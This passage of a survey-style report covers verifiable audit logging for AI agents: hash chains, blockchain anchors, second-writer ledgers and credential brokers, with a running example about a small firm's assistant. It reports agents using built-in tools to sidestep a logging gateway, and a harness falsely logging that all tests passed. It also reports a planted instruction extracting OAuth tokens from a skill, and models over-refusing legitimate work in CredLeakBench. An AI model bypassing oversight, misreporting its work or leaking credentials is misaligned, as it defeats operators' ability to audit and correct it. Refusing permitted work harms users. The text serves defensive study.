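Carol supplies $c$, and the lawyer combines it with the old root and checks that the result is $r_6$. If someone had changed entry 2 in the meantime, the first four entries would have a different root, and there would be no practical way to find a $c$ that passes the check. This is called a consistency proof. It needs more digests when the old entries don't form a complete tree, but the number still grows only logarithmically with the log's size.

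The best-known use of both proofs is Certificate Transparency, which Laurie, Langley and Kasper specified in 2013. Websites prove their identity to browsers with certificates issued by authorities. Public logs list these certificates, so a site's owner can look for any that should not have been issued. The log's operator signs each new root, and anyone can request inclusion and consistency proofs.

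A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log and show each to different people. Each version would pass every check on its own. People can discover the fraud only by comparing the roots they received, and Certificate Transparency left the method of comparison for later work. Seyedkazemi Ardebili uses a method that other researchers developed, in which several independent witnesses sign each root before anyone accepts it.

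The way the tree is built can also give two different logs the same root. Bindschaedler and colleagues' software fills an incomplete tree by repeating the last leaf, so a log of three entries has the same root as a log in which the third entry appears twice. The sequence numbers in their records would expose the copy, but a verifier who looked only at the root couldn't detect it.

### Blockchain, timestamp service or transparency log

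The accountant could be replaced by a service that accepts digests automatically. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together and that no single party can easily rewrite. Their recorder groups events into batches called epochs. It builds a Merkle tree with root $M_t$ for each one and links it to the previous epoch:

$$R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1})$$

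The blockchain stores $R_t$ and a pointer to the previous value, but no log entries. The researchers measured the computing work for 100 such transactions on a test network, then estimated the fees from assumed prices. The table gives their estimates for 100,000 events at one event per second. "Layer 2" is a cheaper network that settles its records on Ethereum, a large public blockchain.

| Events per anchor | Exposed period | Cost on layer 2 | Cost on Ethereum itself |
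|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

Layer 2 prices are low enough that cost is no reason to avoid a blockchain. The main argument for using one is that the parties don't have to agree beforehand on whom to trust. For example, one company's agent might delegate a task to another company's agent, and each company might blame the other when the task causes damage. If they never chose a neutral record-keeper, a public blockchain may be the only place where both would accept a commitment.

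But some things still have to be arranged in advance. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that a verifier has to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, and that somebody has to store the log entries and make them available. Without a published account, an operator could keep two logs under two accounts and, once a dispute began, produce the more favorable one. The operator could also delay an anchor, and nobody would notice the delay unless they were watching for it.

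A timestamp service is simpler. It receives a digest of the log and returns it with the time and its own signature, which proves that the log existed in that state by then. A basic service doesn't publish what it has signed, so an operator could have two versions stamped and show only one, or cut a log short and present an older stamp. The firm can prevent this by sending each stamp straight to an auditor.

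A transparency log publishes the digests in a Merkle tree, so an auditor can find everything an operator submitted. The scheme depends on a log operator that both parties accept and witnesses or other readers who compare roots.

Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't build or measure either alternative, so their comparison rests on argument. They concede that a timestamp service or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have agreed on an auditor, and that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for an internal audit. Carol answers to the firm's own directors, so she doesn't need a blockchain. A blockchain would make more sense for two companies that expect their agents to deal with strangers.

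### Four designs for agents

Four systems published in 2026 combine these parts in different ways. Zhang's software is called PunkGo; the others share their names with the papers.

| System | How it protects the log | What a verifier has to trust | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | Hash chain, Merkle tree for each epoch, blockchain anchors | The recorder until a break-in, and the blockchain | 47.6 µs per event (median), 512 bytes per event |
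| PunkGo | One Merkle tree over all events | The program that writes the log, and the computer's owner | Under 1.3 ms per action (median), about 400 actions per second |
| NovaFabric | Signatures, timestamps, Merkle log with witnesses, write-once storage | Capture software, collector, key holder, timestamp service, log operator and witnesses | No measurable delay, 76 KB per run |
| aiAuthZ | Hash chain on a separate machine | The gateway machine, unless someone anchors the chain | At most 0.03 ms per decision, with no separate figure for the chain |

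The overhead figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. PunkGo's figure covers an action's whole path through the system, including permission checks, while Agent Flight Recorder's covers only recording. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe their 48 microseconds as added latency, but their detailed results give it as the total time per event. Ordinary logging took 20.3 microseconds, so the added latency was about 27. About one event in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds because the recorder closed an epoch and signed a blockchain transaction. The researchers expect a working system to submit the transaction in the background.

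All these delays are tiny compared with the time a single model call takes, which ranged from 1.1 to 12.5 seconds in Kodathala's tests. Seyedkazemi Ardebili compared 100 agent runs with and without capture. The median run was 1.8% faster with capture and the mean was 3.2% slower, so any effect was too small to distinguish from normal variation in the model's speed. Performance is therefore a poor reason to leave a log unprotected, although these figures don't include the work of key management and storage.

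Agent Flight Recorder would be the most useful to Carol after the call from Harlow. Each event has a field listing the sources the agent retrieved, with a digest of each, so she could find Alice's note in the record of Bob's request. Structured fields also make the log easier to search. In a simulated incident, a text search of an ordinary log for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant one. This benefit comes from organising the entries well and would exist without hashes.

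In the tampering test, adding Merkle trees to the chain raised detection of edits and deletions from nine positions in ten to all ten. The recorder had already calculated a root for the last epoch, which covered the final event that the chain alone had left uncovered. But the test log's 10,000 events divided evenly into epochs of 100, whereas in a running system up to 99 recent events may not belong to a finished epoch. An intruder who controls the machine could also recalculate any root that the recorder hasn't yet anchored. Only the version with anchors detected a forked log, meaning a second history that starts from the same early events, and it did so at all ten positions tested.

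PunkGo is for people who run agents on their own computers. Zhang argues that they have a right to a verifiable history of what the agents did. A small trusted program, the kernel, stands between the agents and everything they may change, and it writes the log. The kernel protects the history against the agents but not against anyone with full administrator rights, who could stop the kernel, edit the database and rebuild the tree. On a personal computer, that is usually the owner. The log can therefore show owners what their agents did, but other people have little reason to trust a log that the owner could have rewritten. To detect a rewrite, outsiders would have to keep copies of the roots, and PunkGo doesn't yet have a way to compare them.

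NovaFabric packages each run as a "capsule" of logs, settings and file digests, then signs and timestamps it. Its verifier rejected capsules with a changed field, a missing seal or an altered timestamp, the only three kinds of tampering tested. NovaFabric offers more layers of protection than the other systems but depends on more parties, which Seyedkazemi Ardebili lists before claiming any guarantee. The paper also describes how to check a capsule with standard tools, without installing NovaFabric, but no independent verifier has tried this yet.

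aiAuthZ keeps its chain on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. Whenever the agent requests a tool, the gateway allows or denies the call and logs its decision. Each row stores a sequence number, the previous digest and its own digest, and the verifier reports whether the first fault is a missing number, a broken link or a changed row. Someone with full access to the database could still rewrite all the rows. Kodathala says that only an outside anchor would reveal this, and the gateway provides the latest digest for that purpose but leaves the anchoring to the operator. By default the gateway authorises calls without executing them, so an "allow" entry doesn't prove that the action took place.

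### Events that never reach the log

All these methods protect entries after the logging program has written them. They can't show that an entry was true when it was written, or reveal an event the program never logged, such as the Copilot file reads missing from Microsoft's log.

Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal. Their epoch chain reveals a missing epoch, because the next pointer no longer fits, but not an event that someone suppressed before the recorder received it. They suggest, but haven't built, a version that runs the tool gateway in protected hardware that can prove which software it is running. An outsider could then check that the operator hadn't replaced the gateway with one that skips events, although actions that bypass the gateway would remain invisible.

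PunkGo claims completeness only for actions that need the kernel's permission. Similarly, aiAuthZ can only log actions that go through its gateway. Kodathala tested it with two agent programs that still had their own built-in tools for shell commands, files and web access. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never consulted the gateway. The gateway's chain would have passed verification with no entry for the action. Kodathala proposes disabling the overlapping tools, putting the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway, and keeping all credentials on the gateway so that other tools can't use them.

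Missing events can also result from an ordinary bug. Seyedkazemi Ardebili compared NovaFabric's capsules with lists of what each test run should have produced, and found that the records of network calls, file events and human approvals were empty in every real capture. The program had started its capture functions without connecting them to the recorder, and it reported no error. A signature on one of these capsules would still have been valid. After two repairs, network calls appeared in all ten test scenarios. The capsules then contained, on average, 65% of the record types expected in each scenario, partly because NovaFabric cannot yet capture some of them.

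## Checking a log against a second record

Even if Carol chained, signed and anchored every entry in the assistant's log, she wouldn't know whether the assistant had sent an email that the log never recorded. To find out, she needs a record that the assistant's software didn't write. For a single message, she could check Harlow's inbox. If Harlow received an email from the assistant that isn't in the log, the log is incomplete. Financial auditors do something similar when they ask third parties to confirm transactions and then look for those transactions in a firm's books.

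### Why a log can't prove that it is complete

Zhao proves, under stated assumptions, that an auditor can't do without outside evidence of this kind. The proof concerns claims that every action of some type complied with a policy, such as the claim that every email with an attachment in March had a valid grant. It needs four premises:

1. The verdict depends only on the records the auditor reads, so identical records lead to identical verdicts.
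2. The auditor's rule is sound. It returns "supported" only if the claim is true and "contradicted" only if it is false.
3. The agent and the team that runs it write their own log, and they may leave an action out.
4. A violation could have taken place without changing any independent record that the auditor reads.

Suppose the log lists two emails, $a$ and $b$, and both had grants. In one possible history, $w_1$, the agent sent nothing else, so the claim is true. In another, $w_2$, it also sent $c$ without a grant and the log omits it, so the claim is false. The third premise allows the log to be the same in both histories, and the fourth allows the independent records to be the same. If $r(w)$ stands for everything the auditor reads in history $w$, then

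$$r(w_1) = r(w_2) \implies \text{verdict}(w_1) = \text{verdict}(w_2)$$

"Supported" would be wrong in $w_2$ and "contradicted" would be wrong in $w_1$, so a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. This holds for any number of emails, because for every history in which the claim is true, there is an otherwise identical history with one more email, unlogged and without a grant. Therefore, no sound rule can return "supported" while the fourth premise holds.

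Signatures and hash chains don't change this. The team signs the same two entries in both histories, so the signatures, the digests and any anchor are the same. These checks could expose the deletion of the entry for $c$ after an anchor, but in $w_2$ that entry never existed.

One email without a grant can still disprove the claim, as the email to the press address did, because every history that fits the records includes the violation.

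The second premise is stricter than ordinary auditing, which accepts a small risk of error and often relies on samples. Zhao doesn't consider sampling, so the proof rules out certainty but not reasonable confidence. Datadog's method of performing known actions and looking for them in the log can give an auditor some confidence. But it mainly catches gaps that affect everyone's actions, so it wouldn't catch a person who suppresses only the entries that incriminate them.

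### When the second record is wrong or bypassed

If a mail gateway keeps its own log, the fourth premise no longer holds, because email $c$ leaves an entry in that log and the two histories no longer look the same. Zhao assumes that an independent writer like this gateway accurately records whatever passes through it, and that the audited team can't alter or forge its entries.

The impossibility proof holds even if the gateway is unreliable, since that only makes a claim harder to support, but the favourable verdicts depend on a reliable gateway. If the gateway silently loses an hour of its log, an auditor who trusts it may support a false claim. If it attributes a person's email to the agent, the auditor may find a violation that the agent didn't commit.

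Bypassing seems a more common danger than inaccuracy. An agent with a web browser could paste a document into an online form or upload it to a shared drive, and a mail gateway would record neither. In Kodathala's tests, agents carried out a sensitive action with their built-in tools and never consulted the gateway. One open route restores the fourth premise, because the violation could have gone that way. A firm must therefore close the other routes or limit its claim to traffic that passes through the gateway. Zhao notes that the evidence can't settle whether an action bypassed every recorded path.

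The second record also needs enough detail to compare. Nian and colleagues distinguish between an action that a log covers and one that an auditor can reconstruct. A log that lists a database query without its arguments or results covers the query, but an auditor can't tell from it what the agent looked up. Similarly, if the agent's log and the gateway's log each contain four "email sent" entries, they agree even if one email went to the wrong person.

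Another assumption is that the audited team never logs an action that didn't happen. The impossibility proof also holds without this assumption, since dropping it only adds possible histories. But an omission check won't find invented entries, which are a real risk for anyone who relies on a log. Zhao's paper reports no test of its method. In *Hearsay*, Dai and colleagues tested both omissions and invented entries with working agents.

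### Sixteen frameworks with one writer each

*Hearsay* audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Only three keep a log that the harness only adds to. One of those logs has a checksum, but the harness computes it, so an outsider would still have to trust the harness.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, read the source code three times for each verdict and had to cite files and line numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from another company, also found no outside record and agreed with 15 of the 16 verdicts. Two people rechecked 33 verdicts on other properties and agreed with 26, just short of the 80% the researchers had required in advance, so the researchers make no claims about those properties. Of the 16 verdicts on outside records, people rechecked only the one on which the models disagreed, and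 they agreed with Sonnet. The sample contains only frameworks with public source code, which excludes Claude Code, and four of the sixteen had almost no development in the previous year.

Dai and colleagues tested what a hash chain adds by giving one to aider, an open-source coding agent, and then making aider's harness record runs inaccurately. In 14 runs, the harness left the model's reply out of the log. In another 14, it added a sentence the model never produced, saying that all the tests had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. This was bound to happen, but it is a useful demonstration that a valid chain doesn't prove a log is accurate.

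The researchers also found missing entries in the records of software they hadn't modified. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for coding tasks, accepts only one tool call per turn and doesn't record the replies it refuses. With GPT-5.5 as the model, 37 of 412 tool calls were missing from the records, affecting 19 of 28 runs. In 21 cases the model had sent several calls at once, in 14 it had included an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, and two remain unexplained. SWE-agent did tell the model about these refusals.

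How often this happens depends on the model. SWE-agent produced 28 records with each model. By the researchers' automated count, which misses some cases, 4 of the records made with Claude Sonnet 5 would mislead a reader, compared with 12 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 for GPT-5.5. A firm could therefore make its log less complete by switching to a model that sends several calls at once, without changing its logging software. Across all five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, and SWE-agent wrote 31 of them.

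### What careful readers miss

An attentive reader might notice that something was wrong. In their main experiment, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses twice on each of 14 programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from real production systems, and six came from a standard benchmark. Three models then read the 140 records and explained what had gone wrong in the code, quoting the passages they relied on. A fixed rule determined who had written each passage. A quotation counted as corroborated if it came from anything other than the agent's own words, even tool output that the harness had recorded.

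The researchers also made altered copies of 115 records. For each copy, a script removed an item, added one that never happened, or changed one, for example by recording a failed test as passed. They revised the script until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, picked the altered one only slightly more often than chance. The models and a panel of people then judged single copies without seeing the other version.

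| Reader | Named the fault | Quotations corroborated | Quotations it called corroborated | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 69% | 87% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 41% | 96% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 48% | 94% | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | not measured | not measured | 37% | 10% |

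A record is useful for finding out what went wrong, because the models named the fault in at most 17% of runs when they had only the final code. But all three models overestimated the share of their evidence that came from sources other than the agent's account, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

Gemini flagged the most altered copies but also flagged two in five clean ones. For both Gemini and Sonnet, the share of altered copies flagged was 43.5 points higher than the share of clean copies flagged, but a warning from Sonnet is much more likely to be correct. If one record in twenty had been altered, about a third of Sonnet's warnings would be correct, compared with a tenth of Gemini's. However, Sonnet missed half of the altered copies.

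Omissions are particularly hard to detect because a record with a missing entry can still read smoothly. The researchers asked Sonnet and DeepSeek directly whether aider's deliberately false records were faithful. Sonnet called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. For DeepSeek, the counts were 8 of 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones. Both did better with the invented sentence, which Sonnet caught every time and DeepSeek caught 11 times out of 14. But when Sonnet was only asked what had happened in the run, it quoted that sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

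A more detailed log from the same harness can help an auditor find out where an agent went wrong, but that is a different problem from detecting tampering. Shah and Kathrotia recorded every movement of information between an agent's context, memory and environment in 240 test runs, half of which contained injected faults. They detected 98.3% of the faults using the full records, compared with 16.7% using a log of tool calls alone, with no false alarms in either case. But they assume that the harness records events correctly, and they exclude an operator who can rewrite the log.

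### Comparing two records in both directions

To run an agent, a harness must call the model and act on its surroundings, so a separate program can monitor both. Dai and colleagues call this program a second writer and its record the ledger. The second writer copies every request the harness sends to the model and every reply, and it logs each process that starts and each file that changes. The harness can't write to the ledger.

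To compare the two, a program divides each record into units. A unit is one passage of the agent's text, the arguments of one tool call, or the output of one tool. If $L$ is the set of units in the ledger and $R$ the set in the harness's record, then

$$\text{omitted} = L \setminus R \qquad\qquad \text{invented or changed} = R \setminus L$$

where $L \setminus R$ means everything in $L$ that is not in $R$. Both directions are necessary. A search for missing units would find a refused tool call but not an invented sentence, and a search for extra units would do the opposite.

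The matching is mechanical and doesn't rely on a model's judgment. This mattered because giving the ledger to the model readers changed their success at naming faults by at most two points in the main experiment.

Each record format needs a list of exemptions and its own rule for finding units, which takes 15 to 26 lines of code. For example, aider copies some of its error messages into its record, where they look like replies from the model. Without an exemption, the comparison would report them as inventions.

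*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes a similar comparison for agents that investigate failures in cloud systems. The agent writes an account of each step, while separate programs log its tool calls, shell commands and file changes where the agent can't edit them. In the paper's example, the agent reports a search in the Montreal region, but the logged request specifies Ashburn. After each run, a script compares the agent's account with the logs and scores how well they agree. Vispute and Kadam say broader testing is still in progress.

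The two-way test is less informative if one program supplies both records. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) requires every observable effect of a run to match exactly one approved and executed entry in the audit log, and vice versa. The test is meant to check skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads. The harness can check for these matches during a run and stop if the check fails. But the design assumes that nobody has compromised the harness or the log's storage, so it protects an operator against a bad skill but doesn't help an outsider who distrusts the operator.

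In Carol's case, a copy of the model traffic could fill the gap in the log. The harness may not have recorded retrieving a note for Bob, but it had to send the note to the model. The copy would therefore contain Bob's full prompt, including the sentence about dropping Harlow in March. Carol could confirm that the information was in Bob's context before the assistant wrote the email. She would still need the memory store, or a label on the note, to trace the note to Alice.

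### What the comparison found

The second writer exposed all 28 of aider's false records and flagged none of aider's 28 ordinary records from the main experiment. This test was easy because the researchers knew in advance what was false. In the later tests, the comparison program checks one unfamiliar record at a time, which is closer to an auditor's situation.

| Records | Alterations found | Clean records flagged in error |
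|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses with DeepSeek V4 Pro, exemptions partly written afterwards | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the original exemptions, 1 with all of them |
| Three harnesses with GPT-5.5, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The other two harnesses with GPT-5.5, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

In the first of these tests, the comparison found 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 changed units and 38 of 43 inventions. But with only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, it also wrongly flagged nearly a third of the clean records. Most of these false alarms occurred because the harness sometimes records a last tool output when a run ends without sending it back to the model, so the ledger has no copy. The researchers had exempted this case in one format, and they extended the exemption to two others after reading the records. False alarms then fell from 37 to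 one, which shows that they had a common cause but not how the method would perform on new records.

Dai and colleagues fixed the rules and exemptions before running any agent with GPT-5.5. The comparison then found all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 changes and 29 of 30 omissions, and it found no extra units in any of the 84 clean records. When the researchers compared 199 clean records from these two tests with the ledger of a different task, the program flagged every one, so the rules weren't simply too lenient to flag anything.

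Zero errors in 84 independent trials would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to about 3.5%. These trials weren't fully independent, because the same 14 tasks appear six times each. The search for missing units did raise findings on 15 of the 84 clean records, all of them cases where SWE-agent had really dropped tool calls. It also raised findings on 6 of 28 clean records from cline, another coding agent, which shortens long files before recording them. The researchers reasonably don't count these as false alarms, since the records did differ from what the model received, but an auditor would still have to look at each one and decide whether the difference matters.

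The figure of 52 out of 56 includes eight omissions from the opencode harness, which keeps its record in a database. The researchers' scoring program, fixed in advance, couldn't read the exported text properly and found only three of the eight. After they decoded the text, the same search found all eight.

An adversarial test found one gap in the comparison, which the researchers then repaired.

### Events that neither record shows

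The comparison assumes that the model received true information. A faulty harness could defeat it by giving the model the same false information that it writes in the log. Dai and colleagues built a harness that did this. When a test failed, it reported a pass to the model and recorded a pass in the log, so the copied model traffic agreed with the log. The process log still showed the failure, because a program that fails normally ends with a different numerical code from one that succeeds. Comparing these codes with the logged results exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

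An exit code shows whether a program succeeded, but not what it printed. The model never receives the last tool output, and the process log doesn't contain it, so a harness can change its wording without the comparison detecting it. One such change went undetected in the test with rules fixed beforehand. The comparison also can't confirm that a user typed a prompt that appears in the harness's record, because nothing outside the harness recorded the user typing it. If Bob's log contained an invented request from Bob, the second writer's record could show that the harness had sent the request to the model, but not whether Bob had made it. To check that, Carol would need a record from Bob's login session or his messaging service.

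The experiments are also narrow. All five harnesses were coding agents, no task lasted longer than seven minutes, and the researchers operated every system themselves. Their script changed one unit per record, whereas a real bug might damage many entries at once, which would presumably be easier to notice. An agent that works for weeks, uses several models and delegates to other agents would produce more legitimate differences between the records, and each kind of difference might need its own exemption.

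A larger assumption is that the operator is honest. The researchers prevented the harness from writing to the ledger and blocked every network route except the one through the logging program, but the operator set up those restrictions and can remove them. In Zhao's proof, the audited party includes the team that runs the agent, so a ledger kept by that team isn't independent. Such a ledger can protect a firm against faults in a harness it has installed, but it can't by itself convince the firm's customers that the firm has told them the truth.

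### Who could keep the second record

Zhao recommends that every deployment name a second writer for each type of consequential action and routinely compare the records. Several existing services could serve as the second writer, but each can record only part of what an agent does.

| Second writer | What its record can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for mail or other tools | Which actions passed through, with their recipients and contents | Actions by another route, or what the model had read |
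| Authorisation server | Who approved a permission, and for what | Whether the agent used it |
| Operator's copy of model traffic and processes | Prompts, replies, programs run and files changed | Anything the operator removes from it |
| Model provider | Its own copy of prompts and replies | Whether a requested action took place |

The model provider's copy of each call is useful as a second record because the operator can't edit it. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs with fixed rules. Every copy matched their own ledger exactly, and the comparison gave the same results with either version. But when they later tested cline and opencode, which receive the model's replies piece by piece, the provider returned copies for only 72% and 74% of the calls. All the returned copies matched, but the researchers had only their ledger for the remaining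 calls.

An auditor also has to consider who the provider is independent of. If Carol's firm uses a harness from one company and a model from another, the model provider's copy can be used to check both the firm and the harness. With Codex, OpenAI supplies the harness and usually the model. When it supplies both, its copy could still expose a log that the firm had altered, but it would be weaker evidence in a dispute about OpenAI's own software.

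Carol's firm has only three employees and no separate team to run a gateway. If the company that hosts its mail keeps delivery records and will release them, the firm could compare them with the assistant's log to see whether the log omits emails or lists some that were never sent. The comparison wouldn't show why the assistant mentioned March. A copy of the model traffic would help explain that, but it takes more work to set up and holds far more private information.

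Whichever service a firm chooses, it should explain what it means when it calls its log "verified". Shi and DiFranzo recommend stating who checked the log, what evidence they used and how separate they were from whoever took the actions. If full independence is impossible, they want the report to state which assumptions the checker and the actor share and what risk remains.

### Storage and privacy

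The technical overhead seems modest. In the 84 runs with fixed rules, the second writer needed to store about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked. As built, it stored 2.78 times as much, mainly because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file after each step and the second writer kept every version. Passing model calls through the logging program added about one millisecond to each call.

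Privacy is harder to protect. A complete copy of the model traffic contains everything that entered the context, including private memories, customers' data and any password that the harness sent by mistake. To catch one leak of Alice's note, the firm would store another copy of it every time the harness retrieved it. Anyone who could read the ledger could read those memories there, without extracting them through the assistant.

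Storing only hashes would reduce this risk, and hashes are enough to check whether two units are identical. In a related approach, Shah and Kathrotia fill their audit records with identifiers, labels and hashes, so the records average 524 bytes, and put any full text in a separate store with restricted access. Sensitive identifiers can be hashed with a secret key so an outsider can't find them by hashing likely guesses. But if a unit is missing from the harness's log, its hash in the ledger proves only that something is missing. Carol would know that the harness had left something out of the record of Bob's request, but not whether it was Alice's note or a routine error message.

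To check a claim about who received emails, the second writer could keep only the fields that the decision rule needs, as Zhao proposes, with limits on who can read them and for how long. But an investigation of a memory leak needs the text itself, and the firm can't know in advance which prompt will matter. It could encrypt the full prompts, give the key to someone who doesn't run the assistant, and delete the prompts once complaints have had time to arrive, although a complaint from Harlow's manager could still come after the deletion.

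## Keeping secrets out of prompts, artifacts and logs

A full copy of the model traffic contains any password that reached the model, so it is better to keep passwords away from the model. This is easier than protecting a remark like Alice's. The assistant has to read something about Harlow to write Harlow a sensible letter, but only the mail server has to check the mail token, so the assistant can send the letter without reading the token. A firm can therefore let an agent use a secret without showing it to the model.

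In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) say that keeping reusable keys out of the context and anything else the agent can read keeps them out of most of the places where copies would otherwise collect. They caution that an agent can still use a key it never sees to do something harmful.

### One token, many copies

If the mail tool fails and the model reads a configuration file that contains the firm's mail token, the token enters the context. A harness that resends the whole session history, as Codex does, then sends the token to the model provider with every later call in that session.

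The model then commits a script containing the token to the firm's code repository, which records the change, and consolidation copies the token into a memory note. The firm's telemetry, the records that its programs send to a monitoring service, includes the result of the file read. A log kept by a second writer may also contain a copy. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) prints part of an agent's transcript beside a log of the requests its programs made to the operating system, and a cloud key appears in both.

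Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, describe another route, in which credentials an agent loads while debugging end up in an email it sends. They point out that this can happen even when the user wanted every tool call.

When Carol finds out, she deletes the token from the configuration file, but copies remain in the session history, the note, the script, the telemetry and possibly the provider's records. Removing it from the script doesn't help much either, because the repository keeps earlier versions.

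GitGuardian (2026), a company that sells secret-scanning software, examined what a malicious program called Shai-Hulud had collected from 6,943 machines, most of them servers that build and test software. It found 33,185 distinct secrets, which occurred about nine times each on average, for a total of 294,842 occurrences.

The quickest remedy for a leaked token is to revoke it and issue a new one, which makes every copy of the old token useless at once, including those nobody has found. Erasing the old token from a log is a separate problem. People often don't revoke leaked tokens. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

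### Secrets in configuration files, skills and commits

Many agents connect to tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. The analysis found that 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access without giving it a password.

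Fixed keys can leak from the files that store them. GitGuardian scanned public files on GitHub and found 24,008 distinct secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of which it confirmed were valid. The company says the instructions in popular setup guides often involve putting keys in these files. The figures come from a vendor, and without the number of files scanned they don't show how common the practice is.

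The best measurement of credential leakage comes from *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly sampled 17,022 agent skills from a marketplace of 170,226 and searched their text and code for signs of credential handling. They then ran the 3,156 suspicious skills in isolated copies of Claude Code supplied with fake credentials. Each credential carried a marker that showed which skill had leaked it. They ran each of these skills three times normally and three times with a hostile instruction planted in content that the skill processed.

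Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that had shown suspicious behaviour. Of these, 907 had only sent credentials where their descriptions said they would. The other 520, or 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials, 437 through carelessness and 83 on purpose. The true share may be higher, because the search excluded skills with no recognisable credential terms.

Of the 1,371 faults in the 437 careless skills, 1,007 exposed a credential in output, usually through code a developer had added for debugging. Another 249 were credentials written directly into the skill. Of the 107 skills with such credentials, 72% had signs of AI assistance in their commit messages. Chen and colleagues suggest that coding assistants spread the habit, but testing this would require comparing that figure with the rate among skills without the fault. More than 50 independent copies still contained credentials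 that developers had removed from the original repositories.

GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public GitHub commits. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* extends this to AI assistants in general, although the 3.2% covers only Claude Code. Agent-assisted commits may be larger or connect to outside services more often, which would raise the rate regardless of who wrote the code. GitGuardian warns against reading the gap as a simple failure of the tool, since developers decide what to accept.

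There seems to be no comparable measurement for session transcripts and traces, though they can clearly contain secrets. *AgentTell* (2026), a study of agents that operate a web browser, describes the trace that the Browser Use software saves, which records the model's output, the page address and the result of the action at every step. An access token in any of these would be saved too.

### A skill that printed its tokens

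One skill that Chen and colleagues examined, google-workspace, connects an agent to Google's office services. When it ran, it printed an OAuth access token, which gives access to the account for a limited time, and an OAuth refresh token, which can obtain new access tokens.

Printing login tokens is a convenient way for developers to check on their own screens that a login worked. In an agent, the harness captures printed output and adds it to the context, so anyone who could talk to the agent could ask it to show the tokens. The researchers confirmed the leak in their sandbox with an instruction hidden in content that the agent processed.

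The researchers documented an exposure using fake tokens and did not report any theft of real users' tokens. They notified the marketplace about this skill and the other 519. The developer could have avoided the problem by printing "login succeeded".

### How a secret broker works

Withholding credentials from a model protects them better than telling the model to guard them. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tests agents against phishing, which uses fake messages or sites to obtain logins. When the task explicitly requested a login, agents disclosed credentials in 19.9% to 76.7% of cases, depending on the model. Without that request, they leaked less but also refused more legitimate work. Opus 4.8's leakage fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, while its rate of mistaken refusals rose from 6.6% to 88.3%. For nearly every model, the most successful deception was an unencrypted connection, which an ordinary program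 can detect without any judgement.

A secret broker is such a program. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, built one that runs on the same computer as the agent but in a separate process. If the firm used it for mail, and the mail service accepted web requests, a letter to Harlow would go through these steps:

1. The assistant opens a session. The operating system tells the broker which process is calling, so another program can't simply claim to be the assistant.
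2. The assistant asks for permission to send mail. It refers to the token by a label, such as "mail token", and states which server and kind of request it needs.
3. The broker compares this with its policy and allows it, refuses it or asks a person. If it allows the request, it returns an opaque handle, a reference that has no use outside the session.
4. The assistant submits the handle and the letter, with a sequence number, a time and a random value that the broker accepts only once.
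5. The broker checks the request, adds the token and sends the letter.
6. It removes any credentials from the reply, passes on the rest and adds an entry to a hash-chained log.

The check in the fifth step combines several conditions:

$$\text{send}(h, r) \iff \text{live}(h) \;\wedge\; \text{fresh}(r) \;\wedge\; r \in S(h) \;\wedge\; \text{policy}(r)$$

Here $h$ is the handle and $r$ is the request. A handle is live if it belongs to an open session, has uses left, and hasn't expired or been revoked. A request is fresh if it isn't a replay of an earlier one. $S(h)$ is the set of requests within the handle's scope. The last condition lets the broker's policy refuse a request that meets all the others.

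For a web request, the scope fixes the method, server, path, message size and content structure. The broker also rejects any login header the agent supplies. Jin and colleagues contrast this with a general proxy, which would add the key to whatever the agent sent, letting the agent redirect it.

CapSeal has stricter rules for SSH, a protocol for running commands on another computer. Developers often give a program access to an SSH key through a connection that signs whatever the program submits. The program never reads the key but can use it almost without limit. CapSeal's broker instead runs the commands itself and accepts only approved ones. It also checks the other computer's identity against a stored key, so it rejects a different computer using the same name.

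### What CapSeal's tests show

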